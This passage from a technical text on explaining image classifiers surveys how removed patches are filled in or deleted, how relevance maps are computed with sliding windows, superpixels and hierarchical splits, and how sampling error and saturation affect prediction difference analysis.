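A vision transformer can process an image with patches removed without filling them in. It first cuts the picture into patches, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers compare tokens with each other and accept any number of them. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the removed patches after this first step, and the remaining tokens kept their positions. This is not possible in a convolutional network because its filters slide over an unbroken grid.

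The transformer in their experiments, ViT-S, kept its original prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing, and its predictions stayed spread across the classes. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. ViT-S was also less sensitive than ResNet-50 to blacked-out patches, so part of the advantage comes from the network itself, but deleting tokens worked better than blacking out patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same technique and shows masked pictures that transformers classify correctly but ResNet-50 misclassifies.

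Deleting tokens requires no extra computation, since the network has less to process, but it ties the explanation to the token grid. If a superpixel covers only a corner of a token's patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole token, so they also remove pixels outside the superpixel. Prediction difference analysis also defines p(c|**x**\w) as an average over plausible contents of the gap. A transformer with missing tokens instead outputs its prediction for an incomplete image, which may or may not be close to that average.

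### How much of the prediction survives

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose a score for how reliable a way of removing patches is. They divide a picture into n superpixels, remove them in random order and record the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

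$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=0}^{n} f_{\hat{c}}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\Pi(s)}\right) \right]$$

Here ĉ is the original class, Π(s) is the set of s superpixels still visible under the random order π, and f is the classifier's probability after the fill-in model fills in the rest. A score near 1 means the classifier can still recognise the picture from what remains. If the score is near 0, the prediction fails almost as soon as filling begins, even though much of the original picture may still be visible.

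The comparison covered five fill-in models: the average colour of the dataset, pieces of training photographs, a colour from the same picture, classical inpainting from the OpenCV library, and a diffusion model given no class information. The classifiers were a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure, and a vision transformer.

Diffusion consistently had the highest score. Filling patches with pieces of training photographs made the probability fall steeply, even though each piece is a natural image. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the pieces contradicting the original content, which stops the classifier from using the rest of the picture. This supports the argument that marginal sampling produces unrealistic images, and shows that a realistic patch doesn't help much if it doesn't fit its surroundings.

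The choice of fill-in model changed the score by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. But these choices interact. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the one with modern training still predicted the correct class confidently when flat patches covered much of the picture. It apparently learned to ignore uniform areas because its training included many artificially altered pictures. A filling that looks absurd to a person can therefore be harmless for a particular classifier, which is a reason to test a filling that takes little compute on the classifier in question before using it.

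But a high score doesn't guarantee a good filling. A fill-in model that restored the hidden pixels perfectly would score higher than any other, yet it would give every patch a relevance of zero. The score falls when a filling disturbs the classifier, but it also rises when a filling restores what the experimenter wanted to remove. The outline of the hidden region can raise the score too. When superpixels followed whole objects, the three simplest fill-in models scored higher, probably because the shape of the hole revealed the object.

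On the transformer, filling removed patches with the diffusion model gave a score close to that for deleting their tokens, and the network's internal values for the remaining patches were similar too. If the diffusion model had restored much more evidence than the visible patches contain, its score should have been well above the score for deletion. These results are good evidence that diffusion is a fairly neutral filling when patches are removed at random, at least for that one transformer.

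### Small patches and large patches

When a fixed share of the picture was removed, classical and diffusion inpainting worked better with many small superpixels, while filling with the average colour, a colour from the same picture or pieces of other photographs worked better with a few large ones.

Inpainting is harder in the middle of a wide gap because those pixels are farther from the visible ones, as in the row of correlated pixels. In a large gap, the model has to generate an object or a piece of scenery that fits.

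For a constant colour, the edges matter more than the distance. Suppose grey squares cover half of a 224 by 224 picture and no two of them touch. If the squares are 8 by 8 pixels, there are 392 of them, with 12,544 pixels of edge in total. If they are 56 by 56 pixels, there are only eight, with 1,792 pixels of edge, one seventh as much. The small squares also break up the rest of the picture, while the large ones leave whole parts of the object intact. Jain and colleagues likewise found less bias with very large patches, although it did not disappear. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), masking random regions sometimes reduced accuracy much more on a grid of 56 by 56 cells than on a coarser grid of 16 by 16.

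Classical inpainting and diffusion scored worse when the removed patches were superpixels that followed the picture content than when they were plain squares. A hole in the exact shape of a dog is difficult to fill with anything but a dog, because the surroundings still fit one.

### When the generator paints the object back

A strong generator can also fail by filling the gap with something too meaningful. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such failures in diffusion models. In mask hallucination, the model puts an unrelated object into the gap. In mask-shape bias, it uses the gap's outline as a clue and fills it with something of that shape, sometimes the object that the user wanted to remove. *EraseLoRA* (2025) attributes the invented objects to the models' design, which aims to complete a scene consistently. More realism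 does not necessarily help. In the first paper's tests, LaMa, an inpainting network that doesn't use diffusion, beat both ready-made diffusion inpainters on all five measures of image quality, on two sets of pictures.

The quality of the fill also depends on which part of the picture is missing. Agarwal and Nguyen's network removed birds convincingly, but when they removed the background and left the bird, the network painted feathers and beaks into the background. Large gaps are also risky. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses Stable Diffusion to paint in the classifier's second choice, replaces at most half of the picture because beyond that the model often just adds another object.

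In prediction difference analysis, a fill-in model is sometimes right to paint the hidden object back. If a bird's feet and tail are visible on a branch, the hidden part is very probably a bird, and conditional sampling should put one there. It is an error if the model paints the object back more often than the object appears in real photographs with the same surroundings.

Averaging predictions over several fillings reduces random error but does not correct the generator's bias. Suppose a classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 when the image contains a bird and 0.05 when it does not, and the generator paints a bird into 60 percent of its fillings. A single filling gives a weight of evidence of 0 bits if it contains a bird and 7.4 bits if it does not. Over many fillings, the average prediction is 0.56, which gives a weight of evidence of 2.8 bits. The standard error of the average is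 0.13 with ten fillings and 0.04 with a hundred, which take ten times as much computation. If birds really belong in such a gap only 20 percent of the time, the correct average is 0.22 and the correct weight of evidence is 5.0 bits. More fillings from this generator will not raise the result from 2.8 to 5.0 bits, because it would still paint in birds too often.

Inserted objects from other classes are less harmful if they vary between samples. One filling may contain a dog and another a bucket, so the average score for each class rises only a little. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over samples for this reason, and note that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of samples. Averaging doesn't help if the generator inserts the same object, such as a boat, every time.

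The seal study by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues shows several of these problems in practice. They fine-tuned YOLOv9, a program that finds objects in pictures and gives each a confidence score, on 1,897 drone images from Glacier Bay, Alaska. It detected harbour seals with a confidence of at least 0.40 in 44 of 76 test images. They used a segmentation program to outline these seals and Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44 images (82 percent). Mean confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108, apparently with images without detections counted as zero. They conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals rather than the surroundings.

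That seems plausible, especially because their other experiment also supports it. They pasted the original seals onto 15 new backgrounds, making 660 pictures, and the detector missed the seals in only 42 of them (6.4 percent). The beach was the hardest background, where it missed 31.8 percent. Some backgrounds, such as clouds and a studio, also produced false detections, so the new backgrounds were not neutral either.

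Replacing the seals with boats went less well. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector still labelled 10 of those as seals. The other 24 attempts removed the seal without adding a boat. In one case, two fillings looked alike, but one gave no detection and the other gave a detection with a confidence of 0.45. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the generator's random seed for all experiments, which makes the pictures reproducible but doesn't show how much a result depends on the particular filling. Given the resources the method requires, they recommend it for investigating failures and checking a model before use, not for routine work.

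Several precautions can reduce the risk. Yuan and colleagues train the generator to give consistent results when the gap is slightly wider, or rectangular instead of object-shaped. Square patches already hide the object's outline. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniPaint*, introduce a score for flagging invented objects automatically, which compares segments lying entirely inside the filled region with their neighbours. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used the generator Nano Banana 2 to remove objects from 307 scenes. They excluded objects covering more than 30 percent of the picture, widened every mask a little and had 14 people check whether the objects were really gone. Checking by people is feasible for their 1,306 edited pictures, but not for the thousands of fillings needed for a single relevance map.

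### Correcting the output instead of the picture

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the crude filling in place and correct the classifier's response to it. They measure missingness bias by how often the classifier predicts each class:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here p_c is the share of complete pictures that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c is the share after random masking. The bias is zero if masking leaves these shares unchanged. With two equally common classes, a bias of 0.170 means that masking has raised the share of one class from 50 to about 78 percent.

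Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, replaces the class scores **z** for a masked picture with W**z** + **b**. They fit the matrix W and the vector **b** so that the corrected scores lead to the label that the original classifier gave the complete picture, and they leave the classifier unchanged. The training problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

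MCal was tested on text, tables, brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. The image tests used a vision transformer and black patches. On one of the three imaging datasets, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. In the two-class example, a bias of 0.009 corresponds to a rise from 50 to about 57 percent. Filling with the average colour instead of black only reduced the bias to 0.097. Retraining the classifier on masked pictures worked better for the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007, but it takes much more computation and produces a different classifier. On the brain scans, LIME and another common method, SHAP, also gave more accurate explanations with the correction.

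Leaving patches out does not remove the bias for every classifier. Making the transformer ignore the masked patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, left the bias on that same imaging dataset at 0.150, almost as high as before, whereas on ImageNet it nearly eliminated the problem. The difference may arise because medical scans are much more alike than ImageNet photographs, and a classifier with a few classes may have a default answer, such as "healthy", for any scan with little evidence of disease.

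The measure only compares overall shares, so the bias would be zero if masking changed as many predictions from tumour to healthy as from healthy to tumour, even though many individual predictions would be wrong. The training target is also awkward for explanation. Removing a patch that contains the main evidence for a tumour should change the prediction, but the training pulls it back towards the original label. Because W and **b** are the same for all pictures, they can't pull back each prediction separately, but they can shrink or stretch all the scores. Weights of evidence with and without the correction are therefore not comparable.

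For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and **b** contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. They suggest restricting W to its diagonal, which leaves 2,000 numbers across W and **b**. Their masking rates rise in steps of one sixteenth, and a new picture gets the correction for the nearest rate. Removing one 10-by-10-pixel patch masks only 0.2 percent of a picture, so prediction difference analysis would use the correction for a picture with nothing removed.

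## Choosing the patches and computing the map

A fill-in model supplies the values for one removed patch. Making a relevance map also requires deciding which patches to remove and how to turn their scores into pixel scores. Zintgraf and colleagues used the simplest scheme, sliding a square window over every position in the picture.

### The sliding window

The 2017 algorithm first runs the classifier on the intact picture. It also sets up two arrays the size of the picture, both full of zeros. One collects weights of evidence, and the other counts how many windows have covered each pixel. The software then puts a k by k window in a corner of the picture and works through four steps:

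1. It copies the picture and finds the larger l by l square that contains the window.
2. It draws new values for the window from the fill-in model, given the border pixels, and runs the classifier on the altered copy. It does this S times, with fresh values each time.
3. It averages the S probabilities and computes the weight of evidence from that average and the original probability.
4. It adds the weight of evidence to every pixel of the window in the first array, and adds 1 to the same pixels in the second.

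The window then moves by one pixel and the steps repeat until it has been everywhere. Finally the software divides the first array by the second, so that each pixel's relevance is the average over all the windows that contained it:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|W_i|} \sum_{w \in W_i} \mathrm{WE}_w(c \mid \mathbf{x})$$

Here W_i is the set of windows that contain pixel i, and |W_i| is their number.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms in step 3 matters. If two fillings give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.7, which has log-odds of 1.22 bits. Averaging the two log-odds instead would give 1.58 bits.

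The overlap blurs the map, and a small grid shows by how much. Take a picture of 5 by 5 pixels and a window of 2 by 2, which has 16 possible positions. Suppose the classifier uses only the centre pixel, and removing any window that contains it costs 4 bits. Four windows contain the centre pixel, so its average is 4. The pixel to its right also lies in four windows, but only two of them contain the centre, so it gets (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. A diagonal neighbour shares one window with the centre and gets 1. The whole map is

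$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Nine pixels have a positive score, although the classifier uses only one. In general, the effect of a single important pixel spreads over a square with sides of 2k − 1 pixels, which contains 361 pixels when k = 10.

The map is worse near the border. A corner pixel lies in only one window. If the important pixel is in the second row and second column, that window contains it, so the corner pixel gets the full 4 bits, the same as the important pixel.

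### Patch size

Zintgraf and colleagues tried several window sizes on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, keeping the border two pixels wide. To their surprise, removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the positive and negative scores were hard to interpret. Larger windows gave smoother maps that were easier to read, but very large ones made the maps blurry. They chose k = 10 for ImageNet photographs as a compromise.

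The patch size varies with the type of image. Zintgraf and colleagues used cubes with k = 3 for the brain scans. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, found 4 by 4 windows best for handwritten digits, which are only 28 pixels wide. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest letting a doctor adjust the patch size while looking at a scan, since different sizes can reveal different things.

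Zintgraf and colleagues note that a large-window map differs from a small-window map in more than blur. The example of two nearly equal pixels shows why, since under conditional sampling each scored 0.05 alone but the pair scored 2. A larger window also removes other evidence the classifier could have used instead, such as the second half of an eye when the first half is missing.

A large window can score less than the small windows inside it if they contain evidence of opposite signs. The score of a window equals the sum of its pixels' scores only when the classifier's output is a sum over pixels and the fill-in model treats the pixels as independent. The large-window map is then a blurred and rescaled copy of the single-pixel map.

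In the 2016 version of the paper, Zintgraf and colleagues say they would ideally remove every possible set of pixels. A picture with 50,176 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176 such sets, so any practical method can try only a tiny fraction of them. Connected squares are a reasonable choice because neighbouring pixels are most likely to carry the same information. But a square of 10 by 10 pixels can't contain both wheels of a car, so these patches can't show the effect of removing both wheels together.

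### What the sliding window costs

A 10-by-10-pixel window has 215 positions along each side of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, which gives 215² = 46,225 windows. Filling each window ten times requires 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues report running times on a graphics card of 20 minutes per picture for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for the 16-layer VGG network. Their 2016 version, with twenty fillings, took half an hour, one hour and five hours respectively.

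The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to move the window by more than one pixel. Steps of 5 pixels give 43 positions per side, or 1,849 windows, and require 18,490 runs, 25 times fewer than steps of one pixel. The last window then stops four pixels short of the edge, so one should add a final row and column of windows, which brings the total to 19,360 runs. The map becomes coarser because all pixels in a 5 by 5 block lie in the same windows and get the same score. The scores also become noisier because most pixels are in only four windows instead of a hundred.

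Zhou and Kainz kept all the windows and reduced the ten fillings to one. Their version fills the window with the mean of the Gaussian fill-in model and runs the classifier once, which made it about ten times faster. The assumption is that the average output over many fillings is close to the output for the average filling:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{x})\right] \approx f\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\right)$$

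The two sides are exactly equal for the convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums. The units between these layers replace negative values with zero, and they behave like a weighted sum as long as the fillings rarely change a value's sign. For the final softmax step, Zhou and Kainz average the class scores before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this is the same as averaging the log-odds, so it would give 1.58 bits instead of 1.22 in the example above.

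In a test on 200 pictures, with 500 fillings at one fixed position in each, the approximation's error was close to zero for more than half of the pictures. This supports the approximation less than it seems to, because a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at a fixed position often hardly affects the prediction, and then any approximation will be nearly right. The method also goes back to trying a single replacement, the mean of a Gaussian model, which is smoother than any real piece of photograph.

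Zhou and Kainz also estimated the effects of all the windows from the derivative of the prediction, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. They found the maps too noisy to be of much use.

### Superpixels and several scales

Using fewer, larger patches that follow the shapes in the picture also saves time. In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues (2018) divided each picture into 200 superpixels and recoloured each one ten times, using different colours drawn from the same picture. This takes 2,000 runs of the classifier, 231 times fewer than the sliding window, but on GoogLeNet it only cut the time from about 30 minutes to about 3. Their software probably spent most of its time on something other than the network's arithmetic, or ran the pictures one by one.

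Wei and colleagues also varied the number of superpixels from 100 to 400. More superpixels gave more detail but also more noise and more contradictions between neighbours, much as small windows do.

Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, segment the picture five times, into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels, score every superpixel and average the five maps, so that they don't have to choose one size. They remove a superpixel by filling it with random colours resembling those at the edge of the picture, which is usually background. In a photograph with two dogs, removing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63 to 0.01 percent, while removing the other dog or the grass changed it little. The single-scale maps differed a great deal. Two or four regions were enough to show the overall shape of a large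 violin, but the smaller Samoyed was clear only with eight or more.

The table compares the computation each scheme needs for one picture, excluding the run on the original. The times come from different computers, so they can only be compared roughly.

| Scheme | Patches | Classifier runs | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, steps of 1 pixel | 46,225 squares | 462,250 | 20 to 70 minutes |
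| Sliding window, steps of 5 pixels | 1,849 squares | 18,490 | None |
| Zhou and Kainz, one filling | 46,225 squares | 46,225 | About a tenth of the sliding window |
| Wei and colleagues | 200 superpixels | 2,000 | About 3 minutes |
| Seo and colleagues | 62 superpixels at five scales | 62 | About 5 seconds |

Seo and colleagues also compared maps from different methods with the outlines of the objects in 100 pictures, and their own maps matched best. But they had picked photographs of an object on a white background. These suit a method that fills gaps with background colours unusually well, because it can remove the object almost perfectly.

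The crisp outlines that make superpixel maps look convincing come from the segmentation algorithm, which doesn't use the classifier. All the pixels in a superpixel get the same score, so if a whole dog is one superpixel and the classifier only uses the ears, the map highlights the whole dog. With square windows, the ears would have blurred edges but would stand out from the tail.

A poor segmentation leads to a poor explanation. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *DSEG-LIME*, warn that it makes LIME's explanations less consistent. *SWAG* (2021) mentions the concern that superpixels may miss the regions that distinguish one class from another. According to *SWAG*, an earlier method, XRAI, tries to avoid this by using several overlapping sets of superpixels and enlarging each by a fixed amount. *SWAG* proposes using the network's gradients to help set the boundaries.

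### Splitting regions where the prediction changes

All the schemes so far fix the patches before the classifier runs. A hierarchical method starts with large regions and divides only those whose removal substantially changes the prediction, so it needs few classifier runs for unimportant areas such as empty sky.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the hierarchy from the picture itself. Their algorithm starts with single pixels and keeps merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

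$$\text{distance} = (\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region. Regions of similar colour and compact shape therefore merge first, and the area term stops one region from swallowing everything. The last merge produces the whole picture. The explanation then runs through this tree from the top. It repeatedly splits the region with the largest score into the two parts from which it was merged, until it has used up a fixed number of classifier runs, between 100 and 1,000 in their tests. The scores are approximate Shapley values.

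The main competitor to Rashid and colleagues' method cuts rectangles in half, so it needs more cuts to isolate an object, and each cut takes a lot of computation. Fully expanding a balanced tree to depth d takes on the order of 4^d model runs, or about 65,000 at depth 8, where each region covers 1/256 of the picture. Both methods therefore split only selected regions.

In seven experiments with different classifiers and datasets, the tree built from the picture did better overall than the rectangles. Twenty people also ranked maps of the same pictures by helpfulness, and put ShapBPT first in 51 percent of cases and the rectangles first in 6 percent. I would not read too much into this preference, since people tend to like maps that trace the object, whether or not the classifier used its outline.

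Later tests by other groups gave mixed results. Two common pixel-flipping tests remove pixels from the highest-ranked down (deletion, where a fast fall in the prediction is good) or restore them in that order (insertion, where a fast rise is good). *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports both tests on five datasets. The tree built from the picture won four of the five deletion tests, and the rectangles won four of the five insertion tests. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026), the rectangles beat ShapBPT on both tests with ResNet-50 and with VGG, although the two methods may not have had the same number of runs. Cuts that follow the picture may outline the evidence more neatly, but it remains unsettled whether they rank it any better.

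Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the unit of attribution, the thing that receives a score, is a central design decision because changing the units changes the explanation. They use shapes as units. In a greyscale image, the software finds the connected areas that are darker or brighter than each brightness threshold and fills in any holes. These areas are either separate or nested. Each one gets a size class, a geometric label such as "circle" or "elongated", and a positive or negative contribution. An explanation can therefore show that a large elongated shape supports the class and a small rectangle counts against it. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, one can also add them up over a whole class. For instance, the classifier relied on cores labelled as rectangles and arms labelled as complex shapes for spiral galaxies.

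In one comparison, MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per ImageNet picture and ShapBPT took 0.29. The 43 participants in a study chose MorphoSHAP's maps as the most interpretable in 60.1 percent of trials. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect MorphoSHAP to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture.

Because the shapes are nested, small details inside large shapes may get low scores even if the classifier depends on them. The method keeps a pixel visible if at least one shape containing it is still present, so removing an eye changes nothing while the face around it remains. A Shapley value averages over all orders in which the shapes could be added, and the eye can only have an effect in orders where it is added before every shape that encloses it. With three enclosing shapes, that is a quarter of the orders. Pixels outside all the shapes are never removed, so they get no score.

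Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite two methods by Hasić, Halilović and Krivić that use the similarity between superpixels to save time. *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) describes the first, CorrSHAP. It turns each superpixel into a list of numbers, computes the correlation between every two lists, and keeps the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold. It then tries combinations of each superpixel only with those correlated with it. With ResNet-50 and one segmentation algorithm, this cut the time from 25.16 to 0.46 seconds and slightly improved the results of the deletion and insertion tests. The second method, AA-SHAP (2026), uses the affinity between superpixels.

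Concentrating on correlated patches suits the problem of dependent pixels well, since these patches might replace each other. But correlation here only measures how alike patches look. Two patches of the same brick wall are highly correlated and may both be irrelevant, while a beak and a wing look very different and can still be interchangeable evidence for "bird".

Hierarchical search matters most for very large pictures. Microscope slides of tissue can be 100,000 pixels wide, and the 2017 algorithm would need about 100 billion classifier runs for one of them. Danese and colleagues divide the picture into 16 squares and replace each in turn with a very coarse version of itself. They split a square into quarters if its removal changes the class score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level, and repeat this with the smaller squares. If at most m squares need splitting at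 each level, the search takes no more than

$$17 + 4m \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{4w} \right\rceil$$

runs, where L is the width of the picture and w that of the smallest square. For a picture 8,192 pixels wide with one small target and squares down to 8 pixels, that is 49 runs. Covering the same picture with separate squares of 8 pixels would take more than a million. A further 127 runs with random masks rank the regions that the search left unsplit.

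On lymph node slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, the method needed a median of 176 runs. On average, it found the tumour regions better than the other methods that remove regions, but Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and internal values, did better. ShapBPT would have needed an estimated 1.8 terabytes of memory.

The search treats a region as unimportant if removing it changes the score little. Danese and colleagues warn that this fails when evidence is redundant. If a slide has two tumours and either is enough for the diagnosis, removing one may hardly change the score, and the search may never examine that region in detail. A sliding window has the same problem, but it examines every position at full resolution.

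### Reading positive and negative scores

Maps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. A blue patch can still be important, and it does not necessarily lower the class's own score.

Parts of the cockatoo's body, for example, counted against the label, probably because they resemble a white wolf. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class scores are 6 for cockatoo and 4 for white wolf, and that no other class matters. The probability of "cockatoo" is then 0.88. Removing the body lowers the cockatoo score to 5.5 and the wolf score to 2, so the probability of "cockatoo" rises to 0.97. The body's weight of evidence is −2.2 bits because it had added 2 to the wolf score and only 0.5 to the cockatoo score.

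One can test this explanation without running the classifier again. Every run gives the probabilities of all the classes, so the runs for the cockatoo map also provide a map for "white wolf". If the explanation is right, the body should be red there. A map of the class score before softmax would show whether the body also supports "cockatoo" apart from its effect on the other classes' scores.

Wei and colleagues found something similar in a photograph of a macaw, where the long tail supported the label and the body counted against it. They suggest that the body is less distinctive, but that would only explain a score near zero. A negative score requires the body to favour some other class, perhaps another bird. The classifier gave its answer a probability of 99.74 percent, so even a strong blue on the map may represent a tiny change in probability.

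The sign depends on the network as well as the picture. In the 2016 version of the paper, a penguin's head was evidence for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet. The sign can also depend on how the removed patch is filled in. Zhou and Kainz found that the original algorithm and their faster one gave opposite signs to the feathers on a bird's back.

Averaging over windows cancels some positive scores against negative ones. A pixel that lies in fifty windows scoring +2 bits and fifty scoring −2 bits has a relevance of zero, the same as a pixel in plain sky. Cancellation is most likely where a supporting part meets an opposing one, such as at the cockatoo's neck. Some methods drop negative scores. Seo and colleagues set them to zero, so their map of the cockatoo would leave the body blank. Danese and colleagues, who work with slides, split only the regions whose removal lowers the tumour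 score.

### Reporting sampling uncertainty

A weight of evidence from ten fillings is an estimate, and its random error is easy to compute. If the S predictions have an average of p̄ and a standard deviation of s, the standard error in bits is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{S}\;\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\,\ln 2}$$

With ten fillings, an average probability of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the error is 0.29 bits. With an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, it rises to 0.46 bits. Near certainty, tiny differences between fillings produce large errors for the same reason that tiny changes in probability produce large scores.

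Each window has its own random fillings, so averaging a hundred overlapping windows with similar errors divides the error by ten, from 0.46 to about 0.05 bits. With steps of 5 pixels, only four windows cover each pixel, and the error is 0.23 bits. This averaging may explain why Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more than ten fillings, while Zhou and Kainz, who looked at a single window, found that the estimate fluctuated strongly with few fillings.

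Two adjacent pixels share 90 of their 100 windows, so the remaining random error forms smooth blobs about the size of the window rather than speckle. These blobs are easy to mistake for parts of an object. Also, if none of the 46,225 windows had any real effect, about 2,300 would still pass a 5 percent significance test by chance.

A published map should come with a second map of the standard errors, or at least a repeat of the calculation with different random numbers. Blobs that move or change colour between the two runs are noise. Readers also need the original probability, the window size, the step, the number of fillings and the fill-in model.

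A blob that stays in place is not necessarily real evidence, as one of Zhou and Kainz's examples shows. In a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original algorithm marked a large area of bare wall as the strongest evidence for the class. Their version, which fills the window with the smooth mean, did not. When they replaced the mean with the average of ten random fillings, the wall was marked again, and they attributed this to sampling error from too few fillings. But random error should not mark the same wall twice unless both runs used the same random numbers. An average of ten fillings still has about a third of the speckle of a single one, and the network may have been responding to speckle on a plain wall. In that case, drawing a thousand fillings would make the result more precise but would not correct it.

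## When several regions carry the same evidence

A photograph of two zebras contains more evidence for the label "zebra" than a classifier needs. If prediction difference analysis removes one zebra's head, the other head and the stripes on both bodies remain, so the output may hardly change, giving the removed head a score close to zero. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, use the term "saturation" for this condition, in which several features support a class and the output stays the same without some of them.

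Their smallest example has three features, each either 0 or 1. The probability of the class is the largest of the three:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$$

Suppose a classifier's output probability is the maximum of three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. For the input (1, 1, 0), the probability is 1. It stays at 1 if x₁ is unknown, because x₂ is still 1, and likewise if x₂ is unknown. Changing x₃ can't raise it. Prediction difference analysis therefore gives all three features a score of zero, although x₁ and x₂ are each enough for the classification and x₃ contributes nothing.

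### A zebra without its head

Gu and Tresp looked for the same effect in five networks trained on ImageNet. They removed one zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras and recorded the probability of "zebra" before and after. The last column of the table shows their figures converted into weight of evidence, without the Laplace correction.

| Network | Original | Head removed | Fall in probability | Weight of evidence (bits) |
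|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | None visible | Unknown |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.0004 | 2.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | None visible | Unknown |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | −0.0002 | −0.2 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.0094 | 0.6 |

DenseNet's change is more than twenty times as large as VGG16's in probability, but only about a quarter as large in log-odds. VGG16's odds fell from 9,999 to 1,999, a factor of five, or 2.3 bits. This figure is imprecise because the probabilities have only four decimal places. If they are rounded, the true value is between 1.6 and 3.5 bits, and the Laplace correction would reduce the 2.3 bits to about 0.5. Still, the missing head seems to have affected VGG16, and softmax hid most of the effect.

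Softmax explains only part of the saturation. Gu and Tresp repeated the test with class scores and still found saturation in some networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet. Softmax can compress a real change until it is invisible, and using log-odds or class scores undoes that. But the remaining evidence can also be sufficient on its own, as in the example with the maximum. The output is then exactly the same before and after the removal, so no other measure of the difference will help.

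One photograph is weak evidence of how common saturation is. Cutting out a region also had effects of its own. When Gu and Tresp removed parts of a body instead of the head, DenseNet's probability rose to 0.9900 in one version and 0.9873 in the other. These changes, −1.0 and −0.6 bits, are at least as large in magnitude as the change from removing the head.

### Classifying a single patch

Gu and Tresp turn the question round in their contextual PDA. Instead of hiding one feature, they hide all the others and treat the resulting loss as the relevance of the hidden features together:

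$$R_{\setminus i} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(x_i), \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_{\setminus j}$$

Here f(x_i) is the prediction from feature i alone, and n is the number of features. The second formula divides each loss equally among the features hidden at the time.

In the example, x₁ alone gives a prediction of 1, so hiding the other two costs nothing and R\1 = 0. In the same way, R\2 = 0. With only x₃ = 0 visible, Gu and Tresp take the prediction to be 0, so R\3 = 1, which x₁ and x₂ share. The scores are

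$$r_1 = \tfrac{0}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{0}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad r_3 = \tfrac{0}{2} + \tfrac{0}{2} = 0$$

This is the answer we would want, but it depends on treating a hidden feature as 0. Their own definition averages over the hidden features' possible values. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 in three cases out of four, so R\3 is only 0.25 and the scores are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.

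Even with this sharing, the map ranks patches only by how well the classifier does with each one alone, because r_i simplifies to f(x_i)/(n − 1) plus a constant that is the same for every feature. This works when one patch is enough. But suppose the classifier needs both x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃. No single feature then produces the class, so every R is 1 and all three features score 1, including x₃. Ordinary PDA gets this case right.

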